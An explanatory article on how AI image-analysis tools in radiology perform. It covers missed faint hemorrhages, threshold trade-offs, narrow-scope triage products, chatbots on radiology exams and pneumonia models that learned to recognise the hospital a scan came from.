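Subarachnoid blood is hard to detect partly because it spreads out in thin layers. Radiologists measure brightness on CT in Hounsfield units, a scale on which water is 0, the fluid around the brain about 5, gray matter about 40 and fresh blood about 60. If a layer of blood 1 millimeter thick lies flat in a slice 5 millimeters thick, with fluid filling the other 4 millimeters, its pixels show the average, (60 + 4 × 5)/5 = 16, which is brighter than fluid but darker than the brain next to it. Thinner slices reduce this averaging but add noise. *Diagnostic performance and clinical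 applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a meta-analysis, reports that such software has a sensitivity of only 80 to 84 percent for subarachnoid hemorrhage. It also notes that these layers are easy to confuse with normal structures and that subarachnoid cases make up only about a tenth of the hemorrhages in most datasets, which gives a network fewer examples to learn from.

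The auditors also recorded a reason for 64 of the 69 false alarms:

| Cause of false alarm | Scans |
|---|---|
| Motion artifacts | 21 |
| Tumors as dense as fresh blood | 15 |
| Calcified structures | 14 |
| Bright venous sinuses (large veins) | 10 |
| Aneurysms | 2 |
| Bright tentorium (a fold of membrane) | 1 |
| Brain swelling | 1 |
| Unknown | 5 |

Movement accounts for 30 percent of the false positives in the audit, more than the 16 to 20 percent that the two evaluations of CT software mentioned earlier attributed to artifacts. Like the Erlangen study, the audit doesn't report how many correctly unflagged scans had movement, so it can't show how much more likely movement makes a false positive. Most of the other causes really are bright on CT, so a threshold low enough to catch a faint layer of blood will probably also catch more of them.

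The auditor looked at each scan, then at the original report and the software's output, and then decided whether the software was right. An auditor unsure about a faint line could easily have accepted a negative report and a negative software result, which would hide some misses. Only one auditor reviewed each scan, so there is also no record of which hemorrhages a second expert would have disputed. Pettet and colleagues therefore call their figures agreement with radiologists, not sensitivity and specificity. They also had no access to qER's scores, so they could not tell whether the 16 missed scans fell just below the threshold or far below it.

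Sensitivity also depends on the mix of patients. Pettet and colleagues cite a sensitivity of about 97 percent for qER in a Swedish stroke registry and 82 percent among Indian inpatients and outpatients. Patients in a stroke registry have all had a stroke, so their hemorrhages are probably larger than those on unselected emergency scans.

### Three products on the same scans

Comparing products is informative only if they are tested on the same scans. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) tested three hemorrhage detectors on the same 3,902 emergency head CTs from a Stockholm hospital, each at its manufacturer's default threshold. One detector was Aidoc's, and the other two manufacturers asked to remain anonymous. In routine care, an on-call radiologist, usually a resident, had already read every scan, and a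 board-certified radiologist had read it again within a few days.

| | Hemorrhages caught (of 176) | Missed | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First radiologist | 152 | 24 | 21 | 87.9% |
| Second radiologist | 168 | 8 | 17 | 90.8% |
| Product A | 108 | 68 | 105 | 50.7% |
| Product B | 112 | 64 | 94 | 54.4% |
| Aidoc | 159 | 17 | 39 | 80.3% |

Products A and B missed about four times as many hemorrhages as Aidoc and also raised more than twice as many false alarms. They were worse at telling blood from everything else on this hospital's scans, because a higher threshold alone would have caused more misses but fewer false alarms. The two products also raised different kinds of false alarms. Of the 110 structures that Product A wrongly marked, 85 were the falx (the membrane between the halves of the brain) or a venous sinus. Product B marked these only 7 times, but it marked ordinary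 brain tissue 23 times and, in 17 places, something the reviewers could not identify.

The 24 hemorrhages that the first radiologist missed were often hard for software too. Product B caught 64 percent of all the hemorrhages, so it should have caught about 15 of these 24 if its errors were independent of the radiologist's, but it caught only 3. Product A caught 3 or 6, depending on which of the paper's tables one uses, and Aidoc caught 17, or 71 percent, compared with 90 percent of all the hemorrhages. According to Järlevi and colleagues, the hemorrhages that the radiologists overlooked were mostly very small, shallow subdural ones over the top of the brain. Similarly, in *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*, software caught only 6 of the 12 hemorrhages that residents had missed, most of them small patches of subarachnoid blood or subdural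 layers 2 to 5 millimeters thick.

Even so, adding Aidoc's correct flags to the first radiologist's findings would have raised sensitivity from 86 to 96 percent. This calculation assumes that the radiologist accepts every correct flag and rejects every false one, and Järlevi and colleagues present it as an upper limit.

The total of 176 hemorrhages is a minimum. A general radiologist re-examined the 385 scans that at least one of the five readers had called positive or uncertain, and consulted a neuroradiologist when in doubt. Nobody rechecked the other 3,517, which both radiologists and all three products had called negative. Järlevi and colleagues argue that these scans are unlikely to contain a clinically significant hemorrhage, given the double reading and the hospital's quality controls. They concede that subtle hemorrhages may remain and expect them to inflate specificity and negative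 predictive value slightly.

The larger effect would be on sensitivity. Suppose that 18 of the 3,517 scans, or half a percent, contain a hemorrhage that both Aidoc and the readers missed. Aidoc's sensitivity would drop from 90 percent (159/176) to 82 percent (159/194), while its specificity would fall by less than a hundredth of a percentage point and its negative predictive value from 99.5 to 99.1 percent. Agreement among five readers is good evidence that a scan has no large hemorrhage, but weaker evidence that it has no faint one, because readers tend to miss the same faint hemorrhages.

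### Grading nodules by how visible they are

*Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* (Yoshida, Takamatsu and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how faintness affects software's detection of lung lesions. It used 1,847 examinations from lung screening in the Japanese prefecture of Ishikawa, all marked as suspected lung cancer after two doctors had read each chest X-ray. A radiologist who had not seen the software's output drew a box around each lesion and graded its visibility from 1 (very subtle) to 4 (well visible). The software counted as having found the lesion if the center of the radiologist's box fell inside the software's box.

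The three programs tested were research versions from one Japanese company, LPIXEL, and differ from the products it sells. All three detected a smaller share of lesions as visibility fell, with the sharpest drop between grades 2 and 1. Only 168 lesions (9 percent) had grade 1, the lowest, while 620 (34 percent) had grade 2. A test set with few very subtle lesions would show little of this decline.

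| | Lesions detected | False marks per normal examination |
|---|---|---|
| First human reader | 59.3% | 0.002 |
| Software A | 65.8% | 0.081 |
| Software B | 62.5% | 0.065 |
| Software C | 77.3% | 0.147 |

LPIXEL made Software B by retraining Software A to raise fewer false alarms, but B also found fewer lesions. Software C, which is designed to detect a wider range of lung abnormalities, found the most lesions and raised the most false alarms. About 0.9 percent of examinations in the program led to a suspicion of cancer. At that rate, among 10,000 people screened, Software C would mark roughly 70 of 90 suspicious lesions and add some 1,460 false marks, about 21 for every correct one.

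The comparison with the human readers may be biased in either direction. The reference standard was the second reader's judgement, with no biopsy or systematic follow-up, so a "missed" lesion is one that the second reader considered suspicious and the first did not. Lesions too faint for either reader were never included in the study. But the double reading had already cleared the normal examinations, which makes the first readers' false-alarm rate look better than it was. The readers could also consult earlier X-rays, which help to show that an old scar has not changed, whereas the software analyzed each image alone.

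### Twenty-nine errors under one rule and none under another

Even when everyone can see a nodule, they may not agree on what counts as a positive scan. In *The Stockholm Pilot study for Lung cancer Screening*, Grundberg, Kalinowska and colleagues (2026) offered a low-dose chest CT to women aged 54 to 74 who were heavy smokers or had recently quit. Two radiologists read each of the 990 scans. A scan was positive if it showed a nodule with a maximum diameter of 8 millimeters or more, and intermediate if the nodule measured at least 6 but less than 8 millimeters. Intermediate scans were to be repeated in 6 to 12 months. There were 55 positive scans and 152 intermediate ones.

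The team also ran AI-Rad Companion, a Siemens program that detects and measures nodules. It missed the nodule on 23 of these scans and put another 6 in too low a category, which gives 29 errors in 207 scans and a sensitivity of 86 percent. When Grundberg and colleagues reassessed the 29 scans by the 2025 criteria of the European Society of Thoracic Imaging (ESTI), which use volume, all 29 were negative.

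The two rules can differ this much because diameter is a poor guide to volume. A round nodule 8 millimeters across has a volume of (π/6) × 8³, or 268 cubic millimeters. An oval one measuring 8 by 4 by 4 millimeters has the same maximum diameter but only a quarter of the volume, 67 cubic millimeters. The rules also treat density differently. The Stockholm rules counted nodules of any density, including the hazy patches called ground-glass nodules, while the software measures only solid nodules and the solid parts of mixed ones, which Grundberg and colleagues note is consistent with the ESTI criteria. Part of what the study first recorded as error was therefore a mismatch between two definitions, the kind of shift in which the correct label changes for the same image.

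Grundberg and colleagues conclude that the software's true sensitivity may be higher than 86 percent. That is possible, but they reclassified only the scans on which the software had fallen short. Some of the 178 on which it had agreed with the radiologists would probably have become negative as well, and others might have moved to a different category. Calculating a new sensitivity would require applying the new criteria to all 990 scans. The radiologists could also see the software's results while reading, so the original reference standard was not fully independent of the software.

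The software missed none of the 15 lung cancers diagnosed by April 2025. At that date, 14 other women with positive scans still had no diagnosis or treatment, mainly because they had small ground-glass lesions, and 19 more remained under observation. Any slow-growing cancers among these women would not yet appear in the results.

### The price of a lower threshold

For a hospital worried about faint findings, the obvious remedy is a lower threshold. The right level depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Let M be the harm of a missed hemorrhage and F the harm of a false alarm. If a score s is well calibrated, leaving the scan unflagged has an expected harm of s × M, and flagging it has an expected harm of (1 − s) × F. Flagging is better when s × M is larger than (1 − s) × F, which gives a threshold of

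t = F / (F + M)

If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold should be 0.1. The earlier threshold of 0.7 would make sense only if a false alarm were more than twice as harmful as a miss (0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.3), a judgment few doctors would accept for brain hemorrhage. In practice, models' scores are often poorly calibrated, so manufacturers and hospitals have to choose a threshold by counting errors on actual scans.

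*Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm*, by Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues (2026), reports results for a Siemens prototype on 2,960 head CTs in Würzburg, Germany. The prototype missed 20 of 314 hemorrhages and raised 101 false alarms. It also gave each result a confidence score from 50 to 100 percent, based partly on how close the scan was to the decision threshold. Flagging every result below 60 percent reduced the misses to 16 but gave radiologists 73 more scans to review. The paper gives the reduction as three misses in one place, while its totals imply four, so radiologists would review about 18 to 24 extra scans for each additional hemorrhage found.

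The software classified the remaining 16 missed scans as negative with a confidence of at least 60 percent, so most of the hemorrhages it missed were not borderline by its own measure. Slightly lowering the threshold helps only when the network has partly detected a faint hemorrhage. If none of its filters respond to the blood, the score may be as low as that of a healthy brain, and a threshold low enough to catch the hemorrhage would flag a large share of normal scans.

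Additional training produced a better trade-off between misses and false alarms. Tombach and colleagues ran 996 scans through both an early version of the prototype and the current one. Misses fell from 23 to 12 while false alarms rose from 22 to 44, or two extra false alarms for each extra hemorrhage detected. The developers had added training cases and detailed outlines of the blood, so the change involved more than a shift in the threshold. The positive predictive value still fell from 78 to 67 percent.

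### Do tiny misses matter?

All of this depends on M, the harm of a miss, which many radiologists would put close to zero for the smallest hemorrhages. The British auditors' remark that none of the 16 misses was significant supports this view, as does a French evaluation of another version of qER. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool* (Mabit, Lepoittevin and colleagues, 2025) traced the outcomes of the 11 patients with head injuries whose hemorrhages the software had missed. A neuroradiologist and a neurosurgeon put 10 of them in category 1 and one in category 2 of NIRIS, a severity scale for head-injury scans. None of the 11 needed surgery. Two died, one of a massive ischemic stroke and the other of complications of COVID-19.

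But the radiologists had identified all 11 hemorrhages in their final reports, and the patients spent 1 to 24 days in hospital. Their outcomes show that a small hemorrhage usually does little harm when doctors know about it, but not what happens when a patient is sent home with the hemorrhage undetected.

For the Berlin study *Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies*, Kundisch, Hönning and colleagues (2021) ran Aidoc's software on 4,946 archived scans from 18 hospitals and found 29 hemorrhages that the original reports had missed. When the team checked the records more than seven months after the scans, two of these patients had died, both of unrelated causes. Six had returned for scans after further falls, and the blood had resorbed. The doctors called back only one patient, at the prompting of his employer's liability insurer. In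 the Australian study *Retrospective analysis and prospective validation of an AI-based software*, Aidoc's software found four unreported hemorrhages in 2,916 scans. Two of those patients had later scans, which showed that the blood was gone.

These are small numbers, and neither study systematically followed the patients who did not come back. The Berlin doctors also judged that a correct report would have changed the care of 16 of the 29 patients, usually by keeping them under observation for one to three days. Five of the 16 were taking anticoagulants, which reduce clotting and can make a small hemorrhage grow. Where possible, the doctors would have paused the drug until a follow-up scan about four weeks later. The patients appear to have come to no harm, but they ran a risk their doctors would have tried to reduce.

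The hemorrhages that the software misses are not always tiny or mild. Of the 33 that Aidoc's program missed in Berlin, 17 were at least 5 millimeters across and the largest measured 18 millimeters. Among 29 patients with hemorrhages who died in hospital, the program missed the hemorrhage in 3, or 10 percent, which is close to its overall miss rate of 12 percent. The hospital was not yet using the software, so these misses could not have contributed to the deaths.

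A small hemorrhage can also be an early one. *AI-assisted hemorrhage detection following endovascular stroke treatment* examined scans taken after doctors had treated patients' blocked brain arteries from inside the vessel. The hemorrhages that the software or the radiology reports missed were often subtle, and some were confirmed only when they later grew.

The harm from a missed finding depends heavily on the treatment that follows. Pettet and colleagues point out that doctors must rule out a hemorrhage before giving a stroke patient a clot-dissolving drug. A thin layer of blood matters far more for that patient than for one admitted for observation. False alarms can also do harm by changing treatment. Järlevi and colleagues warn that withholding anticoagulants from an older patient because of a hemorrhage that isn't there can have severe consequences.

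## Software built for one finding and the rest of the image

Software can also miss disease that is large and obvious. Suppose a 62-year-old smoker with a cough has a chest X-ray that shows a 4-centimeter mass in the right lung. The hospital runs the X-ray through a tool built to detect pneumothorax, air between the lung and the chest wall that lets the lung collapse.

Suppose the network condenses its last maps to three numbers (a real one has hundreds or more). It computes 0.1 for a thin line parallel to the ribs, 0.2 for a dark area without blood vessels and 0.9 for a dense, round shape. The line and the dark area are signs of pneumothorax, so training has given them weights of 4 and 3. Round shapes didn't help to predict the labels, so their weight is 0. Training has also set a constant of −4, which gives

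z = 4 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.9 − 4 = −3

and a score of 1/(1 + e³), or about 0.05. The tool correctly leaves the X-ray unflagged, since the man has no pneumothorax. Without the mass, the third number would drop to 0 and the score would still be 0.05.

Training does not teach a pneumothorax detector to distinguish a healthy scan from one with a different abnormality. A training scan with a mass but no pneumothorax has the label 0, just like a healthy scan, so the model is trained to give both a low score. The danger is that a busy doctor will see "negative" beside the patient's name and take it to mean "normal".

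To detect masses as well, the developers would need labels for masses and a second set of final weights to produce a second score. Even a program that scores ten findings gives no score for any others. Some products combine their scores into a single result, normal or abnormal, which makes it easy for users to forget that the result covers only a fixed list of conditions.

### A hospital's 410 test cases

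Trillium Health Partners, a hospital group in Mississauga, Ontario, tested such a product before deciding how to use it. *The Challenge Dataset* (2022), a preprint by Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues that was not peer reviewed, describes the test. The product, from an unnamed developer, analyzed frontal chest X-rays for ten conditions of the lungs, their lining and the mediastinum (the space between the lungs that contains the heart). It returned one result, normal or abnormal, with a heat map and a confidence score. The hospital group planned to use it for triage. The developer reported a sensitivity of 95.9 percent and a specificity of 93.4 percent.

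The team took the hospital's 250 most recent frontal chest X-rays and added 160 chosen to be difficult. They found many of these by searching radiology reports for words such as "bullet", "aneurysm" and "situs inversus" (organs on the opposite side from usual). A radiologist confirmed the findings. For comparison, the team trained three research models on public X-ray collections.

| Group | X-rays | Product's sensitivity | Research models' sensitivity |
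|---|---|---|---|
| Most recent | 250 | 75.2% | 53–71% |
| Poor image quality | 40 | 80% | 60–80% |
| Critical findings | 40 | 52.5% | 38–50% |
| Unusual findings | 20 | 50% | 25–35% |
| A single finding only | 20 | 50% | 15–35% |
| Pneumothorax | 40 | 60% | 55–70% |

The product detected 21 of the 40 critical cases (52.5 percent) and 10 of the 20 unusual ones (50 percent), compared with the developer's figure of 95.9 percent. The preprint's abstract gives the drops from that figure, 43.4 and 45.9 percent, which are easy to misread as sensitivities. With so few cases, the true sensitivity for unusual findings could be anywhere from 27 to 73 percent, still well below the developer's figure.

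Part of the drop may come from different definitions. The hospital counted every kind of abnormality as positive, and the developer may have counted only the ten conditions on its list. Scope is unlikely to explain all the misses, though. The product could evidently detect pneumothorax, since it caught a very small one that two of the research models missed, but it still missed 16 of 40.

The result for X-rays with a single finding suggests that the overall sensitivity overstates how well the software detects individual findings. An abnormal X-ray counts as correctly classified if the software flags anything on it. If the software detects each finding half the time, independently, it will flag 50 percent of X-rays with one finding but 87.5 percent of those with three (1 − 0.5³). Patients with several abnormalities therefore raise the overall sensitivity, even if the software misses the most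 important one.

The most serious miss was a pneumomediastinum, or air in the mediastinum, which can signal a surgical emergency such as a torn esophagus. The radiologist who audited the errors considered the case obvious, yet the product and all three research models classified the X-ray as normal. The three public collections have labels for pneumothorax but none for pneumomediastinum, so the research models couldn't learn it directly. The reason for the commercial product's miss is less certain, because its list included mediastinal conditions but the preprint doesn't specify which ones.

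These results are from one version of one product in 2022, and developers have since tried to cover this gap. In September 2026, the FDA granted Breakthrough Device status to triage software for pneumomediastinum and lung collapse on chest X-rays (Hall, 2026, *FDA Issues Breakthrough Device Designation for AI CXR Triage Software*). That status speeds up the agency's review but doesn't permit sale. In the same month, DeepHealth obtained clearance for a chest X-ray product that marks nodules, pneumothorax, mediastinal abnormalities and other findings (Hall, 2026, *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*). A hospital would still need a test like Trillium's to learn whether either product catches the kind of case that all four models missed. Sanayei and colleagues estimate that a hospital of Trillium's size, with about 40,000 X-rays a year, could collect over 80 percent of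 such a test set in six months.

### Age, scan type, surgery and history

An intended use can specify age limits as well as findings. These limits matter because healthy anatomy changes over a lifetime. The growth plates in a child's bones are dark lines that a network trained on adults could mistake for fractures. The stroke MRI tool tested in Denmark has an upper age limit of 75 years.

The product at Trillium was also limited by scan type, accepting only X-rays taken with the beam entering through the patient's back. Patients too ill to stand, who are among the most likely to have a critical finding, are usually X-rayed in bed from the front, which makes the heart look larger. Software can also be limited by the size of a finding. *Qure.ai Adds Two FDA Clearances* (2026), a company press release, describes a CT tool for lung nodules of 4 to 30 millimeters. Radiologists call anything larger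 a mass, so the invented patient's 4-centimeter tumor would be too big for the tool.

Surgery can make a normal scan look diseased. After surgeons remove a lung, fluid gradually fills the space, and half the chest turns white on an X-ray. After a mastectomy, less tissue absorbs the beam, so the lung on that side looks darker. Sanayei and colleagues included both operations in their search terms for unusual cases, but 20 X-rays were too few to measure the effect of either.

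Most image-reading software also has no access to the earlier scans that the Japanese screening doctors could consult, or to the referral, which might mention that the patient fell on her left side. Some newer systems use this information. The model in the *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) drafts reports from the images, earlier scans and clinical context. So do experimental models from Mosaic, an American company. *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency in Research Study*, a Mosaic Clinical Technologies press release about the company's own unpublished research, reports results on 237,905 past examinations. With the models, the number of findings confirmed by expert panels rose by an average of about 40 percent across 50 conditions. If researchers outside the company confirm that figure, it would mean that the original radiologists left a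 great deal out of their reports.

### When one finding ends the search

Radiologists sometimes find one abnormality and then miss a second on the same image, an error they call satisfaction of search. A radiologist who has found a broken rib can explain the patient's pain and may look less carefully at the lungs.

Software doesn't make this error in the same way. It computes every score from the same maps, and a high score for one finding doesn't stop it from computing the next. But a radiologist can take the software's flag as the first finding and then stop looking.

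Two of the Trillium cases show how this could happen. One patient had sickle cell disease, which had made the bones abnormally dense. The commercial product and two research models flagged the X-ray, so the evaluation counted three correct results, although none of them had identified the bone abnormality. One research model reported an opacity in the lungs that wasn't there, and another reported an enlarged heart. A radiologist who found the lungs clear might dismiss the flag as a false alarm and not look at the bones. Another patient had a lung mass and enlarged lymph nodes, a possible sign that cancer had spread. All the models reacted to the mass, but only one detected the nodes.

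Sanayei and colleagues tested the software without a radiologist, so they couldn't measure how often a flag has this effect. They cite older mammography studies in which readers who used an error-prone detection program missed more suspicious findings than readers who used none.

### Products that cover many findings

Developers have broadened their products in two main ways, the first of which is adding separate tools. Qure.ai, which made the hemorrhage detector in the British audit, now says its products have FDA clearance for more than 40 findings.

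The other is to start from a foundation model, a large network that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. In January 2026, the FDA cleared Aidoc's CARE Multi-triage CT Body, which uses one to flag 11 urgent findings on CT scans of the chest, abdomen and pelvis. The company tested it on 1,769 archived scans of patients aged 18 or over from six American sites, with 280 scans for each finding, according to Innolitics, a firm that summarizes FDA documents. Innolitics' *BriefCase-Triage* reports a sensitivity of 96.5 percent and a specificity of 96.4 percent for pelvic fractures, compared with a target of over 80 percent for each.

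Those figures are far better than the 2022 product's, but they come from a narrower test. Aidoc measured whether the software detects 11 findings it was designed for, whereas Trillium measured whether a product detects anything wrong with the patient. An undetected ruptured spleen would count as a miss in a test like Trillium's, but in one like Aidoc's it would count only if it were one of the listed findings.

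Research models cover many more findings. RADAR, from Alibaba's DAMO Academy and a hospital in Hangzhou, covers 146 in 18 abdominal structures. Its developers trained it on 424,911 CT examinations by matching each organ in the image with the sentences about that organ in the radiology report, without drawing outlines or labeling scans by hand. Its average AUC was 0.913, compared with 0.776 for the best competing model of the same type, according to il Fatto Nisseno's *Salute* (2026). At eight outside centers, it fell slightly to 0.895.

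The developers also compared RADAR with 26 radiologists on the scans of 300 patients. On average, it did better than 23 of them, and the three who outperformed it were all senior, according to 澎湃新闻's Chinese news report *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026). When the radiologists used RADAR's output, their sensitivity rose by about 10 percent and their reading time fell by 31 percent. The comparison favors the software somewhat, because in a clinic radiologists would also have the patient's symptoms, history and blood tests. It is still strong evidence that software can cover many findings without being less accurate on common ones.

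### General-purpose models

Chatbots that accept images have no fixed list of findings. A user can upload any scan and ask what is wrong with it. The chatbots' results have improved quickly but vary a lot between tasks and model versions.

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) used 50 difficult cases from several types of scan. Board-certified radiologists diagnosed 83 percent correctly, trainees 45 percent and GPT-5, the best model at the time, 30 percent. Two months later, Gemini 3.0 Pro reached 51 percent on the same cases, according to CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*.

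The laboratory's second version has 200 cases and also scores confidence. A correct answer given with high confidence earns full points, a wrong one given with the same confidence loses as many, and "I don't know" earns nothing. A model that is always fully confident and right 60 percent of the time would get 400 of the 2,000 points (2,000 × (0.6 − 0.4)). One that answers only 45 percent of the cases, all correctly and with full confidence, would get 900. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, radiologists scored 988.7 and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy of the models, close to that of the radiologists, so the remaining gap is largely due to models answering when they should have said "I don't know".

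These are deliberately hard cases, and a model that solves some of them can still fail at routine detection. In a study of wrist X-rays published in October 2026, GPT-5 missed 83 of 170 fractures and reported fractures on 59 of 200 X-rays that had none, according to Arab48's Arabic news report *"تشات جي بي تي" يفشل في امتحان قراءة صور الأشعة* (2026). The researchers gave it one frontal image per case and no patient history, and they did not test radiologists on the same images. GPT-5 was more than a year old by then, so newer models may do better.

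Overall accuracy can hide this weakness. *Evaluation of GPT-5 for Esophageal Cancer Staging Using Fluorodeoxyglucose Positron Emission Tomography* tested whether models could detect the spread of cancer to lymph nodes in the abdomen. GPT-5 was right in 73 percent of 120 cases, but answering "no" every time would have been right in 71 percent. It detected only 5 of the 35 patients with affected nodes, while radiologists detected 20.

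Some models may also answer questions partly without using the images. In *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination*, GPT-5.1 did not score significantly better with the images than with the question text alone, though Gemini 3 Pro made good use of them.

Models trained specifically for radiology seem to write more reliable reports. Harrison.ai's *Domain beats generalist where it counts* describes a 2026 study in which American radiologists compared four systems on 212 chest X-rays. They accepted up to 75.5 percent of the reports from the company's Harrison.Rad 1 and between 16 and 57 percent of the others'. The company is promoting its own product, and even at its best figure, radiologists rejected about one report in four. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review by Diaz-Perdomo, Losada-Peña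 and colleagues (2026), found that generative models did not match specialists on complex tasks, though only 3 of its 21 studies tested such models.

A written report also makes omissions harder to interpret. If a draft doesn't mention the ribs, the model may have found them normal or may not have assessed them. The text also doesn't come with a score that a hospital can compare with a threshold. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* acknowledges that generative models have no built-in measure of confidence and describes an attempt to derive one from the network's internal signals.

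### Rare findings and accumulating false alarms

Broader software would have helped the hypothetical patient with the lung mass. It helps less with rare diseases, because even a large training set contains few examples of them. If a condition appears in one examination in 10,000, RADAR's 424,911 examinations contain about 42 cases, and the model can learn only from those that the radiologists mentioned in their reports.

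As with hemorrhages of different sizes, a good average can hide failures on rare findings. If a model had an AUC of 0.93 for 140 findings and 0.52 (little better than chance) for six others, its average would still be 0.913. This probably didn't happen with RADAR, since its developers say it also did well on less common findings, but the average alone can't rule it out. A hospital worried about a particular emergency needs the result for that emergency and the number of cases it is based on.

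Each added finding also brings its own false alarms. Suppose software checks for 20 findings with a specificity of 98 percent each, and its errors are independent. The chance that a scan with none of the 20 findings gets through without a false alarm is 0.98²⁰, or 67 percent, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33 percent

With 146 findings, 95 percent of scans would have at least one false alarm. Real errors are not independent, because a blurred image or a shallow breath can set off several false alarms on the same scan, leaving more of the other scans with none. If all 20 false alarms always fell on the same scans, only 2 percent of scans would have any. The true figure for a given product is between 2 and 33 percent, and a hospital can find it only by counting flagged scans.

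The Trillium result fits this pattern. On the 250 most recent X-rays, the product's specificity was 82.9 percent, about the combined specificity of ten independent detectors at 98.1 percent each (0.981¹⁰ ≈ 0.83).

Aidoc claims that its 11-finding product raises roughly ten times fewer false alerts than the best single-condition tools. It also reports an average specificity of 98 percent in the study that the FDA reviewed. If errors were independent, checking for 11 findings at that rate would raise a false alarm on 20 percent of scans that show none of them. Both claims can be true only if the product does considerably better on everyday scans than it did in the study, or if the single-condition tools have a specificity much lower than 98 percent.

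For rare findings, most flags will be false alarms. If a condition appears on 1 of every 1,000 scans, software with a sensitivity of 97 percent and a specificity of 98 percent will be right about only about 5 percent of the scans it flags. Software that checks for 20 independent findings would need a specificity of 99.7 percent on each to keep the chance of any false alarm to 5 percent. Developers can reach that by raising the thresholds, but the software will then miss more cases of each disease.

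## Pneumonia models that recognized the hospital

A chest X-ray carries traces of the hospital where it was taken, such as the lettering of the left or right marker, the brightness of the borders and the way the technicians position patients. If pneumonia is much more common at one hospital than at another, these traces predict pneumonia, and a network can lower its training loss by using them.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues measured the effect in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). They knew of no earlier study that had tested whether a neural network for radiology works at hospitals that supplied none of its training data. They collected 158,323 frontal chest X-rays: 112,120 from the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network of hospitals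 in Indiana. They trained a convolutional network on X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and tested each version on new patients. The table gives the AUCs.

| Trained on | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays had an AUC of 0.931 on a test set that mixed patients from the two, but its AUC fell significantly, to 0.815, in Indiana. The two single-hospital networks also did significantly worse at each other's hospital than at their own. The other two of the five comparisons tested the single-hospital networks in Indiana and found no significant drop, but only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia, so the study could easily have missed a moderate decline.

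A network's drop in score at another hospital can overstate the effect of unfamiliar data, because some hospitals' scans are harder to read or have worse labels. The Mount Sinai network scored 0.085 lower on NIH scans than on Mount Sinai's. But the NIH's own network scored 0.750 on the NIH scans, only 0.033 higher than the Mount Sinai network. On Mount Sinai's scans, the local network's advantage was larger, at 0.107.

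### How recognizing the hospital raises the AUC

The network trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on the mixed test set. When Zech and colleagues tested it on each hospital's patients separately, its AUC was only 0.733 for NIH and 0.805 for Mount Sinai.

Suppose two hospitals have 1,000 X-rays each. At hospital A, 30 percent show pneumonia, and at hospital B, 3 percent do. A model ignores the lungs and gives every scan from A a score of 0.30 and every scan from B a score of 0.03. The AUC compares each of the 330 scans with pneumonia with each of the 1,670 without, which makes 551,100 pairs:

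| Scan with pneumonia | Scan without | Pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A | From B | 300 × 970 = 291,000 | 291,000 (all correct) |
| From A | From A | 300 × 700 = 210,000 | 105,000 (ties count half) |
| From B | From B | 30 × 970 = 29,100 | 14,550 (ties count half) |
| From B | From A | 30 × 700 = 21,000 | 0 (all wrong) |

Across both hospitals, the AUC is 410,550/551,100, or 0.745. Within each hospital, every pair is a tie, so the AUC is 0.5 and the model is useless to the doctors there.

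The real difference was greater, with pneumonia on 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2 percent of the NIH ones. Zech and colleagues calculated that a model using only the hospital would reach an AUC of 0.861 on the mixed test set. At those rates, roughly 73 percent of the pairs consist of a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it. To reach 0.931 overall, the network must have ranked about 98 percent of the pairs from different hospitals correctly, a far higher share than within either hospital.

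The inflated AUC would have misled a hospital that bought the software. With the threshold set to catch at least 95 percent of pneumonias, specificity was 71 percent on the mixed test set and 23 percent in Indiana.

### Two experiments on the hospital cue

A high mixed score doesn't prove that the network recognized hospitals, since Mount Sinai's patients were also sicker. Zech and colleagues therefore trained a network to identify the source of an X-ray. It was right for over 99.9 percent of scans from the NIH (22,050 of 22,062) and Mount Sinai (8,386 of 8,388), and for 96 percent of those from Indiana. The metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right was an especially strong clue, but the network could identify the source without it. When the team divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the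 NIH with at least 95 percent certainty.

The second experiment tested whether a pneumonia network would use this information. The team assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every group, 5 percent of patients had pneumonia, but the split of those cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
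|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia prevalence was 9 percent at one hospital and 1 percent at the other, a difference the paper rounds to tenfold, the internal AUC rose from 0.739 to as much as 0.860. The AUC in Indiana did not improve and even appeared to fall, but this estimate is very uncertain because the Indiana data included 39 pneumonia cases. The 95 percent confidence interval there was 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced group and 0.548 to 0.752 for the group with 9 percent prevalence at Mount Sinai.

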